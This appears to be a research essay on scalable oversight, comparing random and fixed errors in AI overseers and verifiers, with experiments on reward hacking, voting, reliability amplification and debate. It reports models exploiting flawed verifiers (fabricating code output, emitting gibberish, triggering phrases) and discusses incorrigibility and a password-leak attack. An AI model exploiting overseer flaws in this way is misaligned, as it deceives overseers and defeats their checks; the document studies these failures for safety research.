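This model assumes that the learner samples every answer in proportion to its probability. A real learner gets no reward for an answer it never gives. A training run of 500 steps with 256 answers per step samples 128,000 answers, so if the answer that exploits a flaw has a probability of one in a million, it appears in only about 12% of runs. Whether a fixed flaw does any damage can therefore depend on luck and on which answers the learner already tends to give.

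A learner finds a flaw in the overseer much more easily when answers close to the flaw earn partial credit. Suppose an answer fools the overseer only if it has the right setting on each of twenty two-way features, such as a formal tone or a cited source. Random answers match all twenty about once in a million tries. If each matching feature raises the score a little, the learner can pick up the features separately and soon gives answers that have all twenty. Random verdicts can give this partial credit by accident. If an overseer accepts some near misses 10% of the time and closer ones 30% of the time, the learner can move toward the closer ones, whereas a strict yes-or-no threshold would reject them all.

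A learner can come to exploit a flaw in the overseer without anyone trying to fool the overseer. The learner may be working on something unrelated when it happens on a line of thought that triggers the flaw, and training reinforces that line of thought because it scored well.

### When a fresh verdict is worse

Randomness is a weakness if the learner can submit the same answer repeatedly and needs only one acceptance. Take an overseer that accepts each bad answer with probability 1%, and submit one bad answer 100 times. The chance that it gets through is

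1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A deterministic overseer that wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers will accept a given bad answer either every time or never. If a bad answer is picked at random and submitted repeatedly, the chance that it has been accepted at least once is 1% after the first attempt and still 1% after a hundred. An automated agent can make such repeated attempts if it can keep calling a grader until it passes.

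Now suppose the learner writes 100 different bad answers, has each scored once, and picks the one with the highest score. The chance that at least one passes the random overseer is again 63%. The chance is the same with the deterministic overseer if its false acceptances are scattered arbitrarily among the bad answers, because each new answer is then another independent chance of finding one.

If the learner repeats the winning answer, the deterministic overseer accepts it again, while the random overseer accepts it only 1% of the time. Training on repeated scores therefore reinforces the answer under the deterministic overseer and mostly erases it under the random one.

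As with imitation, training can't distinguish the two overseers if no question-answer pair recurs and the fixed errors have no pattern. This holds even though the learner now uses earlier scores to choose its answers.

### Experiments with randomly flipped rewards

Most experiments use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a *verifier* (a program or model that checks answers) gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025), Lv, Xie and colleagues trained the language model Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and flipped the rewards on a random share of them. With clean rewards, the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of test problems, rose from 5% to a peak of 75.85%. It reached 72.02% with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, but the model failed to learn at 50%, where J is zero.

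Lv and colleagues flipped all the rewards for a question together, so every wrong answer to those questions received a higher reward than every right one. They argued that flipping the rewards of individual outputs would only slow training. Later experiments by Plesner, included in Gupta and Joshi's survey, suggest instead that individual flips are more harmful. Flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, whereas the best result stayed within 2 points of clean training when whole groups were flipped at rates up to 15%. The studies used different tasks and training methods, so it isn't clear that either kind of flip is less harmful in general.

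The effect also depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped rewards, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues think that noise does little harm to a model that already reasons well, because a wrongly rewarded answer may still contain useful reasoning. To test this, they stopped checking answers and gave a reward of 0.025 for each use of a phrase such as "First I need to", drawn from a list of forty. This reward is a deterministic overseer with a serious flaw, since it ignores whether the answer is correct, but accuracy still rose at first, peaking at 70.21%. It then fell because the model kept revisiting its own reasoning until it ran out of room to answer.

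These results should be discounted heavily, however. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, according to a study that Gupta and Joshi review. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the gain must have come from something else. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) notes that methods using noisy or random rewards on Qwen2.5 fail to transfer to the Llama and OLMo model families, and suggests that the test problems were in Qwen's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A 40% flip rate that lowers Qwen's score on this test by four points may lower another model's score far more on problems that weren't in its training data.

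### Experiments with predictable errors

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and predictable scoring errors on the same task. The models had to add and subtract several decimal numbers, and the experimenters built faults into a program that could otherwise check every answer perfectly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with four answers to each of 64 new questions per step. The training method reinforces answers that score above the average for their question. The table shows the percentage of new problems each trained model solved in one attempt.

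| Verifier's fault | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 20% of wrong answers | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Always rejects a common way of formatting formulas | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Always accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2 | 54.3 |
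| Always accepts outputs containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Always accepts outputs containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors lowered performance by between 1.5 and 13.5 points in these rows. Predictable false acceptances did much more damage, and the amount depended on what the model had to do to trigger them. When the trigger was "Certainly", the model started its answers with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. Nearly every answer then earned full reward, so comparing answers within each group no longer showed which ones to reinforce, and learning stalled. When the trigger was "python", the model wrote code, didn't run it, and made up the output. Training rewarded this habit, which replaced the arithmetic, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The pattern held over three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo.

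To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's *conditional advantage* as how much better, on average, outputs containing the trigger really are than their group as a whole. They tried about sixty three-word phrases as triggers, with a separate training run for each. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of outputs at the start and had a negative conditional advantage. Rewarding it produced a model that repeated the prompt endlessly and got 2% of answers right. "To the result" was about as common but tended to appear in correct work, and that run levelled off at 68%. "Let me verify" was rarer, at 5.9%, and had a slightly negative conditional advantage. The model stopped using it and reached 89%. "Add the first" was rarer still, but it tended to appear in correct work, so the reward for correct answers helped it spread, which held the result to 72%.

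A flaw in the overseer does no harm if the learner never triggers it. The "python" fault had no effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, because that model never produced the word during training.

The comparison in the table can't separate the effects of repeatability and predictability, because the random errors have neither property and the word triggers have both. Egashira and colleagues separated the two in a further experiment by keeping the triggers but making the verifier accept them only some of the time. With "python" accepted 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely; Qwen began to collapse and then partly recovered after about step 100. At 50%, neither model exploited the flaw and training was close to normal.

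The expected-reward argument predicts roughly this. When the flaw works 80% of the time, writing "python" yields slightly less reward than honest arithmetic eventually can, since clean training reaches 85.6% and 93.5%. When it works 50% of the time, honest arithmetic yields more reward from early on. Randomness helped here because it reduced the reward for exploiting the flaw, even though the errors still had an obvious pattern. On a task where honest answers succeed only 30% of the time, exploiting a flaw that works half the time would still yield more reward.

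Predictable rejections are much less dangerous. In one extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, which at first meant almost every answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo repeated English words in a way that got past the language detector. Both models improved at arithmetic late, but without collapsing. However, a model can't work around a verifier that rejects every answer in a whole subject, because no answer in that subject earns a reward.

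A verifier with a lower error rate can do more damage than one with a higher rate. When the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right number, it made fewer errors at the start than when it accepted them on both sides, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided error pushes the model to consistently over- or underestimate.

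### Fixed errors on particular questions

A wrong entry in an answer key is also a fixed error, but it applies to only one question, and what the learner picks up from it may not help on the next. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that such an entry can mislead the learner only if the learner sometimes gives that wrong answer. Otherwise, no answer earns a reward and the learner learns nothing from the question. The paper calls wrong labels that the learner can match *active* and the rest *inactive*.

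Active labels should be hardest for a learner to resist when they match its own most frequent mistakes. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer. In most settings, corrupting up to 30% of the labels left test performance close to that of clean training, and Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science with up to 70% corrupted. Llama learned the corrupted labels almost as fast as the clean ones, which the paper interprets as a sign of memorisation. In a similar experiment in the survey by Gupta and Joshi, performance fell steadily as corruption increased, by an average of 1.5 points at 10% corruption and 9.8 points at 100%.

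These losses are above zero but far smaller than the "python" collapse, even though the overseer's errors are just as fixed. Learning to give one wrong answer to one question doesn't show the learner how to fool the overseer on the next. Gupta and Joshi report the same for programming tasks whose tests let some wrong programs pass. Training scores rose by 8.37 points more than the real results justified, but accuracy on new tasks was unaffected, and wrongly accepted programs didn't become more common over 800 steps.

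Gupta and Joshi conclude that an error's frequency generally matters less than whether the learner can find and reproduce it. They acknowledge that the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### A more accurate verifier that training broke

The faults in these experiments were artificial. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) studied errors that occur naturally in verifiers. When programs used fixed rules to compare final answers with the key, more than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they rejected about 14% of correct answers, often because of an unexpected format. The researchers had a small language model recheck each rejection and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the combined verdicts. The best average score on six mathematics tests rose from 55.0 to 57.3.

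They then fine-tuned the small model to be a better verifier. On a fixed set of answers, it recognized 62% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, up from 49%, and fewer of the answers it accepted were wrong. It did worse as a source of reward. After about 450 training iterations, the verifier's scores rose sharply, while scores from GPT-4o, the researchers' reference judge, lagged and later fell steeply. Qwen had learned to submit a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long stretch of gibberish. The best result in that run was 55.6, barely better than with the rules alone.

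The deterministic rules made many mistakes, but nearly all of them were rejections of correct answers, so there was little to exploit. The original small model had the same sort of flaws as the fine-tuned one, and deliberate attacks exposed them, but Qwen never learned to exploit them in training. Huang and colleagues suspect that Qwen wasn't strong enough. If so, a verifier that works in today's training run may fail with a better learner.

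### Simulated overseers in Codenames

The overseers described so far judged whole answers without help. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* tested whether help with the judgement protects a flawed overseer, using a simplified version of the party game Codenames. The learner, a fine-tuned Llama-2 7B, sees six good words and four bad ones and gives a clue. A fixed program guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops at the first bad one. The true score is the number of good words it guesses.

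Each overseer is a short program that estimates this score by checking which of two words is closer to the clue, and its errors are deterministic. The *lazy* overseer skips two of the good words, so it sometimes scores too low. The *negligent* one skips two of the bad words, and the *biased* one halves their similarity to the clue, so both sometimes score too high.

The experimenters compared three ways of using an overseer. In the base protocol, the overseer estimates the score without help. In *consultancy*, the learner lists the words its clue targets, and the overseer checks only whether the guesser would pick them all. In the *critiques* protocol, a second model points to bad words that it claims the guesser would pick before a target, and the overseer checks only those claims. To expose the overseer's flaws, the experimenters also ran versions with an *adversarial incentive*, which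 rewards the learner for scoring higher than a flawless overseer would allow. The table shows true scores without the incentive, then with it.

| Overseer | Base | Consultancy | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 3.29 / 3.29 | 3.11 / 3.11 | 2.95 / 2.87 |
| Lazy | 3.06 / 2.71 | 3.11 / 3.11 | 2.95 / 2.87 |
| Negligent | 2.78 / 1.73 | 2.70 / 2.35 | 2.95 / 2.87 |
| Biased | 2.69 / 1.46 | 2.76 / 2.38 | 2.60 / 2.40 |

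In the base protocol, the negligent overseer estimated the learner's score at 4.22, but the true score was 2.78. With the incentive, the true score fell to 1.73, while the overseer's estimate fell only to 4.00. The learner's clues were much worse but looked almost as good to the overseer. The true score rose and then declined during training with the incentive. Without it, the true score levelled off while the overseer's score kept climbing, which is easy to mistake for progress without the true score.

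Consultancy removes the effect of laziness entirely, because the overseer no longer has to go through the good words. Critiques also remove the effect of negligence. Neither helps with bias, since the overseer still gets the final comparison wrong. These results follow from how the programs work, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show what share of a human overseer's errors could be removed this way. The experiment also didn't include an overseer that makes random errors, and the two assisted protocols took twice as many training steps as the base protocol.

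The experimenters also replaced the learner with a search that drew eight clues at random and kept the one with the highest reward. Against the negligent overseer in the base protocol, the search had a true score of 2.16 and an overseer score of 4.16. With the adversarial incentive, the true score fell to 1.12, while the overseer score was still 3.83. The search therefore exploited the flaw more than the trained model did, even though it involved no learning.

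### Staying close to an imitator

One proposed defence is to stop the learner from wandering far from what an imitator of the overseer would do. If the imitator almost never gives the answers that trigger a flaw, a learner that stays near it won't give them often either. The usual method subtracts a penalty from the reward, equal to a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the learner from the imitator. The best the learner can then do is

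q(a) ∝ p(a) · exp(S(a) / β),

where p(a) is the imitator's probability of giving answer a. Suppose the imitator gives a flawed answer once in a million times, the overseer scores it 1, and everything else scores 0.6. With β = 0.1, the penalty holds the flawed answer to about 55 in a million. With β = 0.02, it makes up more than 99% of what the learner says. The protection depends on a setting that the developer has to choose without knowing how rare the flaws are.

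*Quantilizing* gives a firmer limit. The learner draws at random from, say, the top 1% of the imitator's answers as ranked by the overseer. No answer can become more than 100 times as likely as it was under the imitator, so the flawed answer's probability stays at or below one in ten thousand. The same limit applies to an excellent answer that the imitator gives once in a million times, while a competitor's unrestricted learner could give that answer more often.

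A strong penalty also makes random errors more harmful. Suppose the imitator gives the right answer 20% of the time and β is 0.1. With a perfect overseer, the formula puts the learner above 99.9%. If the overseer flips 40% of its verdicts at random, the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers shrinks to 0.2, and the learner stops at 65% however long it trains. Lowering β to 0.02 restores the result but removes the protection against the fixed flaw. This may partly explain why experiments with random flips disagree so much. Lv and colleagues used no such penalty and lost less than four points. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that used a penalty and a fixed training budget and lost between 0.2 and 30.7 points. That study also left out a standard stabilising step, so the penalty can't explain the whole difference.

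Christiano considered these constraints tricky but possibly helpful. His more basic objection was that the flaws need fixing anyway, because a competitive system must be able to search many possible actions for the highest-rated one when people use it, and this search will find flaws in the ratings whether or not training did. Iterated amplification also multiplies the searching that individual humans do. He mostly hoped to remove the flaws by security amplification, which aims to make the inputs that trigger them rarer or harder to find.

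Another participant in the discussion replied that a search run by the overseer is likely to be safer than one run by the training process. An overseer knows the situation, so it can decide how many candidates to consider and avoid generating ones that might trigger a flaw, whereas a developer has to set the safeguards on training in advance and apply them everywhere. This is a reason to prefer the overseer's search only if the overseer knows roughly where its own flaws are. If it doesn't, even a small search can trigger one. In the Codenames search, eight random clues were enough to do so when the overseer scoring them ignored two words.

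## How random errors add up over many steps, and how repetition removes them

Splitting a judgement into small steps makes each step easier, but every step is another chance to fail. Suppose each of n steps fails independently with probability ε, and a single failure makes the final verdict wrong. Then

P(verdict wrong) = 1 − (1 − ε)^n.

If each step has a 1% chance of failing, a 10-step judgement fails 9.6% of the time and a 100-step judgement fails 63% of the time. In IDA, the failure rate compounds every round. If each team calls ten copies of the learner, and the learner then imitates the team's mistakes, a failure rate of one in a million grows to about 1% after four rounds and 63% after six.

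A wrong check does not always make the verdict wrong. Suppose the overseer accepts a network defence plan only if all 100 of its parts pass, and each check is wrong 1% of the time. A sound plan needs 100 correct checks, so the overseer rejects it 63% of the time. A plan with one bad part is accepted only if the check on that part fails and none of the other 99 raises a false alarm, which happens 0.4% of the time. Nearly all the accumulated errors are therefore false rejections, and a sound plan still receives a far higher average reward than a flawed one. An overseer that accepts a plan if any one of 100 arguments for it passes tends to make false acceptances instead, accepting a plan with 100 bad arguments 63% of the time.

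### When the same subquestion comes back

When subquestions repeat, errors add up more slowly for a deterministic overseer than for a non-deterministic one. Suppose a 100-step judgement consists of ten different subquestions, each asked ten times. A non-deterministic overseer with a 1% error rate at each step makes at least one error in 63% of such judgements, because its errors are independent. A deterministic overseer that is wrong on an arbitrary 1% of subquestions gets each of the ten right every time or wrong every time, so it makes an error in only 9.6% of judgements. This falls to 1% if all 100 steps use the same subquestion, and rises to 63%, the same as for the non-deterministic overseer, if all 100 subquestions are different.

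Both overseers make one error per 100 steps on average, but the deterministic overseer's errors are clustered, so more of its judgements are free of errors. Repeating a failed 100-step judgement gives the non-deterministic overseer a 37% chance of finishing without an error, while the deterministic overseer fails at the same step again. The deterministic overseer also repeats the same error across otherwise unrelated judgements. For example, if it wrongly treats a certain firewall setting as blocking outside traffic, it misjudges every plan that relies on that setting.

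### Majority votes on one question

The usual remedy for random errors is to ask several times and take the majority verdict. With three independent judgements of a yes-or-no question, each wrong with probability e, the majority is wrong with probability

3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 3e² − 2e³.

A majority vote over three runs reduces a random error rate of 5% to 0.7%, as in the vote among three nearest neighbours. On an input with a fixed error, every run is wrong, so e = 1 and the formula gives 1. An overseer with fixed errors on 5% of inputs is therefore still wrong on 5% after the vote. If an overseer's random error rate on an input is 60%, the vote raises it to 65%.

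The table uses the formula to show how the error rate changes as the number of votes increases. It covers the four overseers from the repeat test and another that is wrong 60% of the time on a twelfth of its questions and right on the rest.

| Overseer | One judgement | Three votes | Five votes | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic: always wrong on 4.96% of inputs | 4.96% | 4.96% | 4.96% | 4.96% |
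| Mixed: always wrong on 4%, wrong 1% of the time on the rest | 4.96% | 4.03% | 4.00% | 4.00% |
| Coin-tossing: wrong half the time on 9.92% of inputs | 4.96% | 4.96% | 4.96% | 4.96% |
| Uniform: wrong 4.96% of the time on every input | 4.96% | 0.71% | 0.11% | 0% |
| Wrong 60% of the time on a twelfth of inputs | 5.00% | 5.40% | 5.69% | 8.33% |

Three votes remove nearly all of the mixed overseer's random errors but none of its fixed errors, which made up most of the total, so further votes hardly help. In the last column, where the number of votes is unlimited, the vote always produces the overseer's most probable verdict. This has the same effect as having a learner always give its most likely answer.

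A developer who has questions with known answers can estimate the effect of voting from two judgements per question. Liu (2026) works out the best and worst results compatible with such data in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*. For the mixed overseer, two judgements per question would show an error rate of 4.96% and an 81% chance that a failure repeats. Liu's formulas then put the error rate after three votes between 4.03% and 5.55%. The mixed overseer would reach the lower figure, but voting could increase the error rate of another overseer with the same two initial numbers.

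Liu also gives a simple test for any overseer that is right more often than not. Three votes are certain to help if two judgements of the same input split, one right and one wrong, more than twice as often as both are wrong. The coin-tossing overseer is exactly at this threshold, since its judgements split on 4.96% of inputs and are both wrong on 2.48%, and voting does not improve its accuracy. All of this assumes that the judgements are independent given the question, which may not be true of real judges.

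*Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) shows that when a task mixes easy and hard questions, adding votes can raise accuracy at first and then lower it. Suppose an overseer is right 85% of the time on half of its questions and 40% of the time on the other half. A single judgement is right 62.5% of the time, a vote of three 64.6%, and a vote of seven 63.9%. With more votes, accuracy sinks towards 50%. Accuracy on the easy questions soon has little room to rise, while accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling, so a trial with three votes would give the wrong idea of the effect of thirty.

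In practice, voting can improve accuracy by almost nothing. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested voting on legal documents with four language models. On 30 targets, a vote of three changed accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points and took three times as many calls. Voting over three calls that varied more did slightly better on those targets, but on 93 others it lowered accuracy by 1.02 points with one model and raised it by 0.36 with another. Voting corrected some wrong answers but also overruled some right answers that only one call had given. The models may have repeated mostly the same errors on every call, or gains on some questions may have cancelled losses on others.

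### Voting at every step

In a long judgement, voting on each step works much better than voting only on the final verdict. Suppose a judgement has 100 steps, each with a random error rate of 1%, and again that any error makes the final yes-or-no verdict wrong. A single run then gives the wrong verdict 63% of the time. Running the whole judgement three times and taking the majority verdict raises this to 70%. Running each step three times and taking the majority result cuts the error rate per step to 0.03%, and the final verdict is then wrong 2.9% of the time. Both methods run 300 steps in total.

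Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this method a long way. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With twenty discs the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. A separate call to a language model chose each move, and the program kept calling until one candidate move was k votes ahead of every other. If the right move has probability p and a single wrong move has the rest, the right one wins with probability

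1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k).

With a 1% error rate, each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong move about 99 times rarer. With a lead of three, about one move in 970,000 is wrong, so a run of a million moves would still fail about two times in three. A lead of four reduces the failure rate of the run to 1.1%, and takes only about four calls per move on average because the first four votes usually agree. The system completed the whole puzzle without an error, using fairly small models that don't reason at length before they answer.

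The method needs the right answer to be more likely than any wrong one at every step. The experiment is good evidence that this held for the puzzle, since a single position where the models reliably chose a wrong move would have ended the run. To guard against errors that several calls might share, Meyerson and colleagues also discarded badly formatted responses instead of repairing them, reasoning that a model that gets the format wrong has probably made other mistakes too. But they chose a task already divided into steps, each with one right answer. Few judgements that need scalable oversight are like that, and dividing them well may be the hardest part.

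### Christiano's reliability amplification

Christiano wanted a version of majority voting for agents that take actions, where there may be many good choices and no two agents may pick the same one. In his model, a randomly drawn agent is an adversary with probability ε and otherwise *benign*, meaning it isn't working against its users. The scheme draws three agents, A, B and C, and lets them talk. Each then proposes an action and votes for every proposal it approves of. The scheme picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

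At ε = 1%, all three agents are benign 97.03% of the time. Two or more are adversaries 0.03% of the time, and the scheme then has no defence. The scheme can help only in the remaining 2.94% of cases, when one adversary faces two benign agents. If the agents can't tell whose proposal is bad and the program picks one of the three at random, the overall failure rate is still 1%, the same as with a single agent. If the bad proposal is chosen only one time in ten, the failure rate falls to 0.32%, and if it is never chosen, to 0.03%. Recognising bad proposals more often than chance therefore lowers the failure rate, and repeating the scheme can lower it further, even when the advantage over chance is small.

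One of Christiano's conditions is that the benign agents must be able to agree on one of many good answers. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks among the hundred at random. If the agents with good answers can't agree, the group can't single out the bad answer, and the failure rate can't go below 1%. Agreement is harder when each action builds on earlier ones. An agent may propose the first step of a plan that only it understands, and once the group has taken that step, the group depends on that agent to finish the plan. The agents therefore need to develop a shared plan that any of them could continue.

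Their abilities must also be roughly balanced. A much cleverer adversary may not get its own proposal chosen, but it can still sway the vote between the two benign proposals towards one with a flaw that only it has noticed. Since one of the three agents is an adversary almost 3ε of the time, the group may be more exposed to this kind of manipulation than a single agent would be. Each agent also has less time to think about its own proposal because it has to criticise two others, so the group may be more reliable but less capable than the same agents working undisturbed.

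### When the gains outrun the losses

Amplification makes the system more capable but less reliable, and reliability amplification does the reverse, so the two might cancel out. Christiano's answer depends on how fast reliability amplification lowers the failure rate, ε. At best, when the benign agents always reach the right consensus, using three agents lowers it to roughly 3ε². If amplification calls ten copies, failures become about ten times as common before the vote. A failure rate that starts at 0.1% then rises to 1% with amplification and falls to 0.03% after the vote, while one that starts at 1% rises to 9.6% and falls only to 2.6%. The break-even point is a starting rate of about 0.35%. Below it, each round makes the system more reliable, so amplification can be repeated until it makes up for the capability lost in discussion.

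With imperfect consensus, the vote only divides the failure rate by some constant R, at a cost of Δ in capability. Let amplification multiply the failure rate by R′ and add Δ′ in capability. The combination comes out ahead if

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

The left side is the capability gained per unit of reliability lost, and the right side is the capability lost per unit of reliability regained. Suppose each round of amplification adds 10 units of capability and makes failures ten times as common, while each round of voting removes 3 units and makes failures a third as common. Three rounds of amplification add 30 units and multiply the failure rate by 1,000. Seven rounds of voting then remove 21 units and divide the failure rate by 2,187. The system ends up 9 units more capable and fails less than half as often as before.

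Christiano thought the condition was plausible but far from certain. He also expected the reliability of the human and of the training process to limit how low the failure rate could go. No one has yet given real values for Δ and R.

### Shah's objection

This arithmetic assumes that ε is the same for every input, which Shah questioned. On inputs where failure is likely, the vote raises the error rate, as in the increase from 60% to 65%.

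He then suggested an answer himself, which was to leave inputs that reliably cause failure to security amplification. Reliability amplification would then deal only with the chance that an agent becomes *incorrigible*, meaning that it stops cooperating with people who try to correct it. Incorrigibility would be a fault in the agent's motivation, whatever question it received, and one incorrigible agent could corrupt a whole tree of subquestions.

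But Shah found this hard to believe too. It seemed to him that an agent would become incorrigible in response to some particular input. If the agents handle only inputs too small to have that effect, it isn't clear why they would have any chance of failing. He also asked whether reliability amplification would still be needed if methods for improving an agent's worst-case behaviour worked perfectly.

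Another reader made the related point that combining three identical agents is useless, and Christiano agreed. Under his definition, a benign agent must be benign on every input, and chance determines which whole agent one gets. This makes the scheme consistent, but it moves Shah's difficulty into the definition, because an agent that behaves well on all but a few inputs no longer counts as benign.

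What counts as a fresh draw in practice depends on where the randomness comes from. Training runs that start from different random numbers can produce different models, and perhaps one run in a hundred goes wrong. Three separately trained models would then count as three draws, but three copies of one model would count as only one, and if that model is bad, all three copies are adversaries. IDA as Christiano and colleagues built it trains one learner and calls it many times, so a vote among copies can remove the randomness in how they sample answers, but not a fault they all share from training.

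### Approval thresholds

An overseer can also avoid the need for agreement by having its judges approve or reject one proposal at a time. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) analyses such a system. A language model, the generator, writes an output. Then n identical checkers, whose verdicts vary because of random sampling, each approve or reject it. If at least k approve, the system releases the output; otherwise the generator writes a new one and the checkers vote again.

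If a single checker approves a certain output with probability a, the output passes with probability

P(a) = Σ C(n, i) · aⁱ · (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n.

Suppose a share b of the generator's outputs is bad, and checkers approve bad outputs with probability a_b and good ones with probability a_g. The share of released outputs that are bad is then

b · P(a_b) / (b · P(a_b) + (1 − b) · P(a_g)).

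In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini solved a maths problem and a scripted user then insisted on a wrong answer. The model ended up with a wrong answer 62 times in 100. Checkers approved 21% of the wrong answers and 73% of the right ones. In the other, a customer-service bot built on GPT-3.5 had to keep a password secret, and an attack prompt made it leak some of the password in 11 of 50 attempts. Checkers approved 18% of the leaks and 95% of the safe replies.

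Watts and Sokol then ran the full system until it had released 1,000 outputs for each task. Of the released maths answers, 15.6% were wrong, and 3.2% of the released replies leaked the password. For the password task, 22% is probably too high a starting point, because the counts from the full run imply that only about 15% of the bot's replies were leaks, so the checkers had fewer leaks to remove.

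Watts and Sokol's description of their system also doesn't match their predictions. They report using six checkers, requiring four approvals, and predicting failure rates of 15.5% and 2.2% from the formula. But the formula gives those rates when three approvals are enough, and gives 3.7% and 0.4% when four are required. The measured results are close to the predictions for three, so a rule that really required four should do considerably better than the reported figures suggest.

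Watts and Sokol prove that, with more checkers and a higher threshold, the failure rate falls exponentially as the amount of generating and checking rises, provided that the output with the highest approval rate is safe. Safe outputs don't have to be common, and the checkers don't have to be very accurate. But the guarantee fails if even one unsafe output has a higher approval rate than every safe one. Suppose checkers approve safe outputs 95% of the time, and one output in a thousand is unsafe but approved 99% of the time. If 100 checkers must all approve, 5.8% of released outputs are unsafe, compared with 0.1% without any checking. With 200 checkers, 79% are unsafe. The share rises because the stricter rule rejects safe outputs more often than the unsafe one, and the generator keeps trying until an output passes.

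This is Shah's objection applied to a single output instead of a question. The problem is also hard to rule out by testing, because a sample of 50 outputs has only a 5% chance of containing one that occurs once in a thousand. Watts and Sokol estimate that their systems could reach one failure in a trillion at 41 to 160 times the cost of an unchecked output, depending on the task and the method of estimation. They extrapolated these figures from one or two small samples per task, and the figures hold only if nothing outside the samples appeals to the checkers more than a good answer does. They acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this when there are so many possible responses.

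### Debate with a human who answers at random

Voting reduces the errors at each step but still requires someone to judge every step. In *debate*, two AI systems instead argue about a result, and a judge with far less time decides between them. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) studies long computations in which some steps consist of asking a human a yes-or-no question. The paper calls the source of these answers an *oracle*. For a literature review on caffeine and learning, one such question might be whether a certain study has a clear methodological flaw.

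If the human always gives the same answer to the same question, the protocol is simple. Debater A writes out the whole computation, debater B points to one step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks that step. The judge asks the human only a fixed number of questions, however long the computation is.

A single spot check is unreliable when the answers are random. If people call a study flawed 75% of the time, an honest debater who writes down "flawed" will lose the check 25% of the time. In the protocol for random answers, the debaters therefore argue about probabilities.

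1. At each step, A states the probability that the next answer is yes.
2. The debaters draw the answer together. Each contributes a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they add the two and drop the whole part of the sum. If either debater chose its number fairly, the result is fair, and the answer is yes if the result is no higher than A's stated probability.
3. B can stop the debate at any step by objecting to the stated probability. The judge then puts the question to humans many times and compares the share of yes answers with A's figure. A wins if the two are close enough, and B wins otherwise.
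4. If B never objects, the last answer in the computation stands.

The judge examines at most one step, so a dishonest A might shift every probability too slightly to detect. Over T steps, shifts of about 1/T can add up to a large change in the result. Suppose the computation rejects a review if people find a flaw in any of its 100 studies. If the real chance of finding a flaw is zero for every study and A puts it at 1%, the chance of rejection rises from zero to 63%.

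Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the computation to be *K-Lipschitz*. If each of the human's answer probabilities changes by at most δ, the probability of the final result must change by less than Kδ. The rule that rejects a review for a flaw in any of 100 studies needs a K of about 100. A rule that picks one of the 100 studies at random and uses its verdict needs a K of only about 1, because the result depends on the average of the probabilities. A majority vote over about 100 evenly balanced questions needs a K of about 8.

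Their theorem covers computations that give the right result at least two thirds of the time when run in full. If A's claim is true and A argues honestly, the judge accepts it with probability at least 3/5, even if B has unlimited computing power. If the claim is false and B is honest, the judge accepts it with probability at most 2/5, whatever A does. Repetition and majority vote reduce random errors in the debate, just as they reduce random errors in a judgement. With about 130 independent debates, the majority is right 99% of the time.

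The number of questions for the human grows with K² and doesn't depend on T, so this saves work only if K is much smaller than the square root of T. A majority vote over evenly balanced questions doesn't meet this condition. Its K is about 0.8 times the square root of the number of questions, so the number of human answers needed to check it by debate is of the same order as the number needed to count the votes. Even with K = 1, the judge in the published protocol collects about 20 million answers to the disputed question to check A's probability to within a sixth of a percentage point. The constants in a proof are often far larger than necessary, but a practical version would need much smaller ones.

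The theorem also takes the human's answer probabilities as the standard of truth. If 75% of raters call a sound study flawed, a debater who states 75% wins, and one who argues that the study is sound loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recognise that human judgement is fallible and that reward models trained to predict it add further flaws. They leave open whether debate can work with an oracle that answers some questions wrongly. Asking more raters from the same population doesn't help with those questions, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of their shared mistake.

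## What can be done about errors that repetition does not remove

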